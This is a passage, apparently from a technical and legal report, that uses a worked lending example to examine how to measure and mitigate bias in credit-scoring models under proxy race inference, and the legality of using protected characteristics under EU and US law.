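For example, suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the other 70% to group A. Suppose also that the applicant's district is home to 2 in every 1,000 members of group B and 0.5 in every 1,000 members of group A. Multiplying the surname share by the district rate gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for group B and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for group A, so the probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.35), or 63%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group, which is not quite true, since relatives often live near each other.

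In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. That version labelled nearly a third of the Black voters as White.

Accurate probabilities are not enough either, because the tester still has to combine them with the decisions. One common method, weighting, counts a person with an 80% probability of belonging to group B as 0.8 of a member of B and 0.2 of a member of A. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 2,000 trial applicants have an 80% probability of belonging to group B, the other 1,000 have a 20% probability, and these probabilities are exactly right. The model would approve 59.2% of the first set and 71.8% of the second. Weighting then gives approval rates of 69.3% for group A and 61.7% for group B. The resulting impact ratio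 is 0.89, which is above 0.8, but the true ratio is 0.72.

Two neighbours with the same surname get the same weights, even if one belongs to group A and the other to group B, so weighting averages out any difference in how the model treats them. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in North Carolina's voter file. The true gap between Black and White voters' rates of Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighted estimate was 24.1.

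Lending data show the same problem. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied about 12,000 applicants on a marketplace for small-business loans. The gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points when the researchers inferred race using BISG and 2.3 points when they used profile photographs. Classification from photographs is also imperfect, but in a separate set of loans it matched people's self-reported race far better than BISG did.

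Proxies can overstate gaps as well as understate them, so a tester cannot treat the result as a minimum. Xin and colleagues linked their voters to local car insurance prices and found that inferred race overstated the gap between Black and White voters by 29% and understated the gap between Asian and White voters by 14%. White voters misclassified as members of a minority group pull that group's average towards the White average, which shrinks the gap. But the errors also cluster in particular neighbourhoods, and because neighbourhoods affect prices, this clustering can widen or narrow the measured gap.

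Better arithmetic recovers much of the loss. In the lender's case, let a and b be the true approval rates of groups A and B. The two observed rates give two equations, 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.592 and 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.718. Solving them gives the correct rates, a = 0.76 and b = 0.55. This works only if, within each group, approval is unrelated to names and addresses. McCartan and colleagues relax this condition for addresses, and their estimate for the voters was 48.5 points, much closer to 54.6 but still too low.

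Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, dropped addresses and took account of income. On partly synthetic mortgage data from Los Angeles, this cut the typical error in the Black–White impact ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. They work for a company that sells software to lenders, so an independent replication would be welcome. But the original error is worrying whoever measured it, because it exceeds the 8-point gap between the lender's ratio of 0.72 and the 0.8 threshold.

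All such corrections rest on assumptions that a tester cannot check without the missing data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot establish the exact size of a disparity, in which case the honest result to report is a range. American lenders have done this kind of testing for longer than almost anyone, but *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on 35 interviews, found that their methods vary widely. Participants partly attributed this to regulators never having said how to run the tests.

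European providers have a more basic difficulty, because BISG relies on American census tables of surnames. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces these with lists of names typical of each group and reports results as good as those of standard BISG. One of its three test cases was religious sect in Lebanon, so the approach can be used outside the United States.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined a system that scored students for possible misuse of college grants. The auditors used totals by migration background from the national statistics office, so they did not have to guess any individual's background. The totals showed that the system disadvantaged students with a non-European background. The auditors then ran a clustering tool that needs no protected data and looks for groups of similar people whom a system treats differently.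 The cluster with the most high-risk scores contained many vocational students living near their parents. This is consistent with the first result, but type of education and distance from parents were inputs to the scoring rule, so the tool largely reproduced the rule. The auditors needed the official totals to connect the cluster with ethnic origin.

The most reliable remedy is to ask people. A trusted third party could hold the answers and return only group results, as Xin and colleagues suggest. In Europe, the law sets conditions for asking, and applicants who decline to answer may differ from those who agree.

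### Records that carry the past

The outcome data can also be wrong. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that rejects creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect historical redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. If the test data have the same flaw, the test will not detect it.

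Suppose the lender charged group B higher interest during its trial, and 100 of the 500 defaulters in that group would have repaid at group A's rate. If the model treats these 100 like the other defaulters, it approves 20 of them. On the recorded outcomes, it approves 450 of 500 repayers in group B, or 90%. If the 100 are counted as people who deserved a loan, it approves 470 of 600, or 78%. The model would still pass the equivalence test, and a bigger trial would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

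In the best-known measurement of such an effect, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American health-care algorithm in 2019. It selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Selecting by health instead would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

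In that case the researchers could use a better outcome because they had the patients' health records. A lender has no record of who would have repaid on fairer terms. It can recalculate its metrics under several assumptions about how many defaults unfair terms caused, but then it reports a range of results and has to defend the assumptions.

### The applicants nobody lent to

Without its trial, the lender would see 450 of the 1,000 applicants in group B repay and 100 default, but it would not know how many of the 450 rejected applicants would have repaid. The true positive rate could be anywhere from 50%, if all of them would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. The lender therefore could not calculate equal opportunity or equalised odds.

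Predictive parity can be tested with data on approved borrowers alone, but accurate scores can still fail the test when one group's approved borrowers are safer than the other's. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) therefore compared profits in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, reasoning that accurately priced loans should earn similar returns across groups. They had all the variables an American online lending platform used, but repayment records only for 79,251 loans it had funded.

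Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%, a difference that was traced partly to overestimated risk for women. The method shows whether women who got loans paid too much, but not how many creditworthy women the platform refused. The platform had also used first names to infer gender and BISG to infer race, so the errors described above apply here too.

Lending to everyone for a while fills the gap but causes more defaults. The lender's trial produced 700 defaults, 560 more than if it had followed the model. At €500 each, the extra defaults lost the lender €280,000, and the trial also harmed people who took on debts they could not repay. The lender could run the trial more cheaply by approving a random tenth of the people the model would refuse and counting each of them ten times. This would cause about 56 extra defaults, but the estimate for group B would rest on 45 people, of whom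 perhaps five would repay. The interval for the true positive rate would run from roughly 83% to 98%, which is too wide for a tolerance of five points.

### Someone else's population

Public benchmark data sets avoid these costs, and researchers rely on them heavily. Two of the most common are the COMPAS court data and Adult, a set of American census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. They are useful for comparing methods, but a result on either is weak evidence about loan applicants in Europe.

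A benchmark can mislead even when it covers the right subject. If the lender's model approves 85% of male and 95% of female repayers in group A, and 98% of male and 82% of female repayers in group B, as in the earlier example, its overall rates are equal at 90% only when half the repayers in each group are women. In a benchmark where 80% of the repayers are men, the same model would approve 87% in group A and about 95% in group B, a gap of nearly eight points. A provider can reweight benchmark results to match its own applicants, but only for characteristics that the benchmark records, and heavy weights can make a result depend on a handful of people.

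## Do bias-mitigation methods work?

Suppose the lender wants to raise its impact ratio from 0.72 to at least 0.8. Hiding ethnic origin from the model, which many people would try first, won't help because the model never had it. The model still produces the gap because inputs such as time in the current job act as proxies. In the earlier example, 720 people in group A and 300 in group B had been in their job for more than two years. Someone who guessed each applicant's group from this alone, choosing A for long tenure and B for short, would be right 71% of the time.

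*Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) names postal code, employment history and spending patterns as common stand-ins for ethnic origin in credit scoring. Earlier experiments cited in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found about as much unfairness when the protected characteristic was left out as when it was included.

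Deletion can even make things worse. If employers' habits explain the shorter tenure in group B, short tenure is a weaker sign of risk there than in group A, but a model that isn't given the group has to treat it the same way in both. Danesi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for keeping all relevant variables at first. To check for hidden proxies, Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict each applicant's group from how much each input contributed to the score. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if their approval rates match.

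### Before, during and after training

Mitigation methods intervene at one of three points. They change the data before training, the training itself, or the decisions afterwards.

Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, changes how much each training record counts. Suppose the lender retrains its model on the 2,000 records from its trial. Each record gets the weight

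P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group, outcome)

The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the share of applicants who would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. Of all applicants, 50% are in group B, 65% repaid, and 25% are in group B and repaid, so repayers in group B get a weight of 0.5 × 0.65 ÷ 0.25 = 1.3.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
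|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 800 | 0.8125 | 650 |
| Group A, defaulted | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, repaid | 500 | 1.3 | 650 |
| Group B, defaulted | 500 | 0.7 | 350 |

In the weighted data, 65% of each group repay, so knowing the group no longer helps to predict repayment. The method does not change any records and works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights. It does not guarantee equal approval rates, because the model still learns from income and tenure. If only 50% of group B really repay, a model trained as if 65% did will tend to score that group's members too high.

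The reductions approach, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, changes the goal of training. The lender first sets a constraint, for example that the gap in approval rates must not exceed five percentage points. The algorithm then minimises

cost of mistakes + λ × (approval rate in A − approval rate in B − 0.05)

with a matching term for a gap in the other direction. Here λ is the price of breaking the constraint. It starts at zero, which gives the ordinary model and a gap of 21 points. The algorithm raises the price, retrains, measures the gap and adjusts the price again, until the constraint roughly holds. The final product is a random mixture of the models from the different rounds.

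Each round is an ordinary training run with a small penalty for approvals in group A and a small bonus for approvals in group B. The lender's threshold of 70 is equivalent to weighting a default at 0.7 and a wrongful refusal at 0.3. On that scale, a penalty and bonus of 0.05 have the same effect as moving the thresholds to 75 for group A and 65 for group B, if the scores are accurate and the model has group membership as an input. Without that input, the model has to apply the penalty through proxies, so it may penalise a member of group B who has long tenure.

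Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed setting such thresholds directly in 2016. Their method does not change the model. The lender plots a curve for each group, showing the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold. For equal opportunity, the lender picks the pair of thresholds with the lowest expected loss among those that give both groups the same true positive rate. Equalised odds is harder, because both rates must match and the two curves may not meet at a useful point. If they don't, the method decides some cases at random, so two people from the same group with the same score can get different answers. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing the groups' rates to differ by up to five percentage points removes the need for randomness.

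The model already has equal error rates, so the lender would choose its thresholds by approval rate instead. It could lower group B's threshold until 608 people pass, or raise group A's threshold until only 687 pass. The table below assumes that 39 of the 58 extra people approved in group B would repay, and that 53 of the 73 people newly refused in group A would have repaid. Both figures are plausible for people who score close to 70.

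| | No change | Approve more in B | Approve fewer in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals, A and B | 760 and 550 | 760 and 608 | 687 and 550 |
| Impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Repayers refused | 130 | 91 | 183 |
| Defaulters approved | 140 | 159 | 120 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 90% and 90% | 90% and 97.8% | 83.4% and 90% |
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 87.5% | 84.9% |

Using thresholds like these means knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision, which raises a legal question of its own.

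### What the large comparisons found

Chen and colleagues tested 17 bias-mitigation methods, some of them variants of one another, on eight prediction tasks from five public data sets. They used seven kinds of model and ran each combination 50 times. On average, fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases. The figure was 59% when fairness was measured by the gap in approval rates, but only 24% when it was measured by the gap in overall error rates. In a quarter of cases, fairness and predictive performance both got worse.

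Reweighing was the best method overall. In 77% of its runs, it either improved both fairness and performance or beat a deliberately crude baseline that trades performance for fairness by replacing randomly chosen predictions with the most common outcome. But in 12% of its runs, both fairness and performance got worse. No method was best in every setting, so a provider cannot justify its choice of method just by citing a ranking.

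Cruz and Hardt thought that many such comparisons were unfair to group thresholds. Researchers usually required the thresholds to achieve exact equality but only required rival methods to come close, and the rivals sometimes started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt instead compared methods at the same tolerance and worked out how accurate the model behind each one would have been without its fairness constraint. They trained 11,000 models on six data sets, mostly American census data. In every case, adding group thresholds to the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried, within the margin of error. The reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

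This is strong evidence, but it covers only tabular data and one family of metrics (equalised odds, exact or approximate). It also depends on starting with accurate scores. On three of the five census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate underlying model, so more elaborate training is sometimes worthwhile for the scores it produces.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group thresholds from Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit, to eight evaluations that included consumer and agricultural lending. The thresholds were meant to equalize the rate of positive predictions across groups. They narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it originally exceeded 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it was below 5 points. Four of the five failures on large gaps came from very small groups, such as seven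 Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in a test set of 1,235. When groups with fewer than 30 people were left out, the thresholds narrowed the large gaps in 13 of 14 cases. The method therefore mostly works on large gaps, and a provider whose model is already close to parity may do better not to use it.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional bias-mitigation methods consistently outperformed those based on language models for this kind of data.

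Many deployers have little choice of method. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) studied a large Canadian college that bought software to flag struggling students and could not change the algorithms its vendor had chosen. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model either, so they tested six corrections on a replica. A bank that buys its credit model would be in a similar position. It could adjust thresholds, but reweighing or retraining would be up to the provider.

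### Gains on one metric, losses on another

If the lender approves more people in group B, it reaches an impact ratio of 0.8. But the true positive rates, which were equal, are now 7.8 points apart, more than the five-point tolerance the lender might have set for equal opportunity. Because the groups repay at different rates, reducing one disparity tends to create another.

A method can do well on one fairness metric and badly on another, and the large comparisons contain many examples. One method tested by Chen and colleagues learns a new version of the data that obscures group membership. It ranked first of 17 at closing the gap in approval rates but fifteenth at closing the gap in overall error rates, and it greatly reduced predictive performance. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that reducing bias on one protected characteristic can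 increase it on another. A lender that mitigates bias for ethnic origin therefore has to retest for sex and age on every metric in its file, including those the model passed the first time.

### Gains that disappear on new data

A correction can also fail for people outside the data the lender tuned it on, as in the fifth failure in Narla's high-gap group. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted students' results with a gap of 23.5 points between the sexes. Thresholds chosen on the training data widened the gap to 36.3 points among new students, because the forest had almost memorised its training records and scored them differently from anyone else's. When Narla chose the thresholds on records kept out of training, the gap fell to 0.7 points. But for the other kinds of model in the same check, held-out records gave smaller improvements than training records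 did.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) examined a different mismatch, in which models were trained on synthetic records generated with noise to protect the privacy of people in the original data. Corrections applied after training remained reliable, while those applied before or during training were more fragile. This fits how these methods work, since a model trained on reweighted data inherits errors in the synthetic data, whereas thresholds set after training can correct the scores the model actually produces. The result may not hold when a population changes over time, because that change differs from the gap between synthetic and real data.

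The lender would have to worry about that kind of change. Suppose it lowers the threshold for group B so that 608 of every 1,000 applicants from that group pass. A year later, a factory that employed many members of group B closes, their incomes fall, and only 530 pass. Group A's figure is still 760, so the ratio falls back to 0.70 even though the model has not changed.

Regular monitoring would catch this. Narla tested a monitor that adds up how far the gap exceeds a tolerance in each period and raises an alert when the total passes a limit, so small changes that last can trigger an alert. It flagged nine of the 21 corrected models almost at once, because the correction had never brought them within the ten-point tolerance. The later drift was simulated, so the test shows that the monitor can work but not how quickly fairness gains fade in real lending.

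### Levelling down

In the last column of the table, the lender meets the four-fifths threshold without approving any more people in group B. Instead, it refuses 73 more people in group A. At least 33 of them would have repaid, since only 40 of that group's approved applicants defaulted. An authority that saw only the impact ratio could not distinguish this outcome from the one in which 58 more people in group B get loans.

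Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that it is built into the usual way of enforcing fairness. Requiring equality between groups does not determine the level at which they should be equal. For example, approving either everybody or nobody would satisfy demographic parity. Developers set this level by choosing the most accurate model that meets the fairness constraint. Changing the predictions the model is least sure about loses the least accuracy, and both groups contain some of these. The most accurate solution therefore usually raises the worse-off group part of the way and lowers the better-off group to meet it.

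Their main example is a cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can improve detection for Black patients until doing so causes too many false alarms. They can then close any remaining gap only by missing more cancers among white patients, which is plainly perverse in medicine because it does nothing for Black patients.

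Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this in practice by running Fairlearn's introductory example with slightly more complex models and enforcing three fairness metrics in turn. Each time, the gap closed because results improved for the worse-off group and worsened for the better-off group. Reweighing, a method in IBM's toolkit, had the same effect on a German credit data set, raising results for women and lowering them for men. The standard reports showed only the size of the gap, so a user would not have noticed that one group's results had worsened.

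Consumer loans provide a more extreme case. In Narla's evaluation, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Setting a separate threshold for each income group brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, compared with under 4% originally and a true default rate of 20%. If a lender had acted on these predictions, low-income borrowers would have been treated much like high-income borrowers but received fewer loans than before. Part of the increase in predicted defaults came from the thresholds' different definition of accuracy, which gave more weight to catching defaulters, rather than from the fairness requirement.

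Studies differ on how common such outcomes are. Earlier research in computer vision found that most fairness methods lowered performance for every group. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose significantly in 64% of cases and fell in 3%, while the advantaged group's fell in 52% and rose in 7%. This evidence suggests that mitigation rarely leaves every group worse off in models like the lender's, but that part of the disadvantaged group's gain normally comes from the advantaged group's loss.

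Whether that is objectionable depends partly on scarcity. If the lender had money for only 1,310 loans, the number it would approve now, every extra loan in group B would have to come from group A. Group A's losses would then benefit group B, whereas Mittelstadt and colleagues object mainly to losses that help nobody. A lender that could fund the extra loans but cuts approvals in group A instead can't justify the cuts by scarcity.

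Another reply, *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), defends the metrics themselves. It argues that critics mistake parity metrics for a complete theory of who should get what. Decision systems always fall short of the ideal, and on this view the metrics test whether one group bears most of the shortfall. That is a good reason to keep measuring gaps, and Mittelstadt and his co-authors also accept the metrics as a diagnostic tool. The 2024 paper concedes, however, that enforcing equality risks levelling down.

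Their own remedy is a minimum rate for every group, such as approving at least 85% of the people who would repay. This removes the reward for lowering any group's rate, but it doesn't specify how large a gap above the minimum is tolerable. A model that approved 100% of repayers in group A and 86% in group B would pass. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a minimum level for each group, which rules out levelling down if the better-off group's minimum is its present level. For the lender, this would mean an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and at least 760 approvals in group A. Only the middle column of the lender's table qualifies. That option would also harm people in group B, 19 more of whom would take on debts they cannot repay.

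### What fairness costs in accuracy

Making a model fairer often makes it less accurate, but not always. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 66% of the cases that Chen and colleagues examined. Their test detects differences that are consistent across 50 runs, so a significant drop may still be too small to matter to a lender. Reweighing improved both fairness and performance in 27% of its runs.

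The loss of accuracy varies widely, even on the same data. On records of American law students, Narla closed 96 to 97% of the gap with each of three models. Two of the models lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, which would be hard to accept in most uses, while the third lost one point. On COMPAS and a large census data set, the loss was 3.5 points or less, and one model became slightly more accurate. These figures again include the effect of changing what the thresholds were meant to optimise, so in some cases they probably overstate the loss caused by fairness itself.

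In the lender's table, approving 58 more people in group B also raises accuracy by one point, because 39 of them repay and accuracy counts every mistake equally. But a default costs the lender €500, while a threshold of 70 implies that a repaid loan earns it about €214. On these figures, the change would cost about €1,100 out of a profit of €181,000 on the trial applicants. Refusing 73 people in group A would cost about €1,400. Both sums are small because people near the threshold are close to break-even. A much larger correction would cost more per person, because it would reach people whose outcomes the model predicts with more certainty.

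All these figures measure accuracy against the repayment records. If those records reflect unfair loan terms in the past, part of the measured drop in accuracy after mitigation may be due to those terms. The lender cannot simply assume this, though, because it could then explain away any drop in accuracy.

### Guidance on choosing a method

ISO/IEC TS 12791, the international specification on unwanted bias, covers mitigation techniques for use throughout a system's life cycle, which fits the evidence better than a single correction before release. The lender can cite it to defend its choice of method, but these methods fail so often that the choice proves little about the result. To show the result, the lender's file would need each group's approval and error rates before and after the change, because the gap between groups alone would not show who had gained and who had lost. Those rates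 would need to be measured on applicants whose records were not used to make the change.

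## Is it lawful to use protected characteristics to correct bias?

Once the lender has recorded applicants' ethnic origin, it could use that information to test the model, to train a new one or to decide on individual applications. Data protection law applies to all three uses. Discrimination law matters least for testing, which does not affect anyone's loan, and most for individual decisions.

### Collecting sensitive data for a test

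The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the processing of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the lender can test for sex bias under the ordinary rules. For ethnic origin it could ask for explicit consent, but van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, doubts that such consent will often be valid, because the organisation has so much more power than the person it asks. Someone who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse.

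Article 4a of the AI Act provides another exception. It replaced Article 10(5) in July 2026 and kept the old conditions. Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) adds deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, where bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Van Bekkum describes a case that the old text left out, in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the dating app Breeze in 2023 that it could, and must, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk, so Breeze had no exception for the sensitive data it needed.

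The lender's high-risk duties do not apply yet, but it can already rely on Article 4a. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, providers need the data to prepare. Everyone who uses the exception must meet six conditions.

| Condition | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively | Explain why it needs real records |
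| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security | Replace names with codes and keep the file away from its lending and marketing systems |
| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Name the analysts who may open the file and log each use |
| (d) No access for other parties | Keep the file in-house |
| (e) Deletion after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before the trial |
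| (f) Written reasons | Record why the test was strictly necessary |

The Commission had proposed relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), and the legislators kept the stricter wording. Drawing on the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, van Bekkum takes "strictly necessary" to require a precisely defined purpose and the least intrusive measure that would achieve it. "Checking for bias" would probably be too vague a purpose. "Establishing whether the gap in true positive rates between groups A and B is under five points" would be better, and it also limits how many people the lender may ask. A trial with 1,000 applicants from each group was only just large enough for that tolerance,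 so the lender can justify 2,000 records with a calculation, but it could hardly justify recording the ethnic origin of all 50,000 past borrowers.

The lender must use synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data if that would be enough. Synthetic data often isn't, because a generator can reproduce the link between ethnic origin and repayment only if it has learned that link from real records. Van Bekkum points out that a provider may therefore need the exception just to create the synthetic data. Group totals are a stronger alternative. The auditors of the Dutch student-grant system got theirs from the national statistics office, and if the lender could do the same, an authority might ask why it collected the data itself. Guessing ethnic origin from surnames doesn't avoid the problem, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait can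 also fall under the special rules.

Some of these safeguards make the results harder to verify. After the lender deletes the ethnic data, an authority can read the test report but cannot rerun the test. To find out a year later whether a correction still works, the lender would have to collect new data and justify doing so again. Van Bekkum thinks the legislators wanted to prevent continuous monitoring with sensitive data. Condition (d) also leaves it unclear whether an outside auditor working under contract counts as another party.

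Van Bekkum reads the old exception as covering only bias in data sets, which would exclude bias that arises in the model or in its use. Article 4a(2) does not mention data sets. Since the lender is also a deployer, it could rely on that paragraph to test its model's decisions.

It is also uncertain which legal basis the lender could rely on under the GDPR. Article 4a lifts the ban on processing sensitive data, but Article 6 of the GDPR separately requires a legal basis for processing any personal data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias. But that duty does not bind the lender until December 2027, and Article 4a(2) expressly creates no duty. Until then, the most likely basis is the lender's "legitimate interests", which gives people a right to object. If many members of one group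 objected, the sample would no longer be representative.

The EDPB and EDPS warned that the word "may" in the second paragraph would cause legal uncertainty. The EDPB and the Commission have been preparing joint guidelines that touch on bias detection. A final version could arrive by the end of 2026, according to *A View from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Data protection authorities supervise this processing, so the lender might have to justify its limited testing to one authority and its extensive data collection to another.

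### Different thresholds for different groups

Suppose the lender raises approvals in group B to 608 by lowering that group's threshold to 65. It would then approve an applicant from group B who scores 67 and refuse one from group A with the same score. This difference in treatment closely fits the Race Equality Directive's definition of direct discrimination, so the lender could not defend it by pointing to a legitimate aim.

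American law calls the use of different thresholds for different racial groups disparate treatment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate by race in any aspect of a credit transaction. In 1991 Congress expressly banned different cut-off scores by race in employment tests. Group thresholds are also hard to reconcile with Article 4a, because the lender would have to record the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as it used the system.

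EU law allows positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. But Article 5 of the directive addresses member states, so a private lender would probably need a national law to rely on. The Court of Justice has also set limits, mostly in cases about women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a priority rule that left room to choose a man after an individual assessment. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a preference for less qualified candidates.

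A lower threshold applied by software is automatic, and it favours an applicant who scores 66 over one who scores 69, so it resembles the rules that failed in earlier cases. The lender could reply that those cases concerned a fixed number of posts, whereas it can lend to both applicants, but it would still be asking a court to extend the case law.

The nearest American equivalent is the special purpose credit programme, which ECOA allows lenders to use to serve disadvantaged groups. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that a 2026 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has also narrowed this option by prohibiting or restricting programmes that target customers by race, sex or religion.

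### Is removing an error a preference?

Defenders of group-aware correction reply that it need not favour anyone. The law professor Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that some uses of race in designing a model only remove unfairness the model would otherwise introduce, and that courts should not treat those uses as affirmative action.

Suppose a model gives certain applicants with short job tenure a score of 66, meaning an estimated 66% chance of repaying, but 72% of those in group B repay and only 60% of those in group A. The score is too low for these applicants in group B and too high for those in group A. If the lender corrects the scores to 72 and 60 and keeps the approval threshold at 70, it approves the group B applicants and refuses the group A applicants. Everyone still needs the same estimated chance of repaying to be approved.

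To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, by contrast, the lender would approve 58 more people in group B, of whom 39 (67%) would repay. That is below the 70% repayment rate it requires of everyone else, so judged by the recorded outcomes, the plan gives group B a preference. It would count as correcting an error only if the records themselves reflected unfair loan terms.

Even an accurate correction may be unlawful, because the same reasoning can work against the group it is meant to help. If members of group B repaid less often than their scores implied, correcting the error would mean lowering their scores because of their ethnic origin, which few defenders of the argument would accept. The Court of Justice took a similar view of sex in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it struck down an exemption that had let insurers use accurate statistics to charge men and women different prices. The lender therefore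 has a good argument that its correction is not a preference, but its case for treating two otherwise identical applicants differently is weaker.

### Using the characteristic only in training

Reweighing and similar methods need group membership only for past applicants. The finished model uses the same types of information for everyone and produces the same result for identical applications, so a claim of direct discrimination is much harder to make. Article 4a covers bias "correction" as well as detection, which suggests that it allows these methods to use group membership if strictly necessary.

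In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the leading American case, New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing the results by race. The Supreme Court called this disparate treatment because the city had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. But the Court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. A lender that retrains its model before scoring anyone is closer to designing a test than to discarding one.

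This route is legally safer but technically cruder. In 2018, Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley used simulated hiring data to test a model that learned to equalise outcomes for men and women without taking sex as an input. The model began to reward long hair, which was irrelevant to the job but more common among women, and this helped long-haired men while hurting short-haired women. An explicit adjustment for sex would have avoided this, but would have been easier to challenge in court.

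### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An American disparate-impact case traditionally has three steps. The claimant shows a disparity, the defendant shows that its practice serves a legitimate business need, and the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the need equally well. Such alternatives are often plausible with machine learning, because many models can be about equally accurate and still approve different people. The same question arises in the EU when a court asks whether the model was "necessary". Because the burden of proof can shift to the lender there, the lender has a stronger reason to search for alternatives in advance.

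Suppose the lender replaces job tenure with records of rent payments and retrains.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, A and B | 760 and 550 | 750 and 600 |
| Repayers approved | 1,170 | 1,198 |
| Defaulters approved | 140 | 152 |
| Profit | €181,000 | €181,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 90% and 90% | 89.8% and 96% |

The alternative model earns the same profit with a smaller gap in approvals, and it does not use ethnic origin to score anyone. The lender needs ethnic data only to compare the two models. But the true positive rates are now six points apart, so the alternative model is less discriminatory on approvals but more discriminatory on true positive rates.

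Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a systematic way to search for less discriminatory models in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). The user chooses a measure of disparity, such as the largest gap between groups in false negative rates, and sets error limits that represent the business need. An optimisation method then looks for the linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs, like a traditional credit scorecard) with the smallest disparity within those limits. It either returns a better model or certifies that none exists.

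The certificate is valuable because an ordinary search may find nothing only because it stopped too early. But it covers only linear models built from the given variables and data, so it would not rule out a better alternative that uses a different kind of model or adds rent records. The result also depends on the measure. The lender's false negative rate is already 10% in each group, so no model could have a smaller gap on that measure.

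*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, examines the limits of searching for less discriminatory models. One limit is that, among hundreds of candidate models, a few will look both accurate and fair on the lender's 2,000 trial applicants by luck. A claimant who already knows the outcomes can also build a model that fits them almost perfectly. Neither model shows that the lender could have found a better one beforehand. The paper concludes that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative cannot work, and that courts also need a standard of reasonableness.

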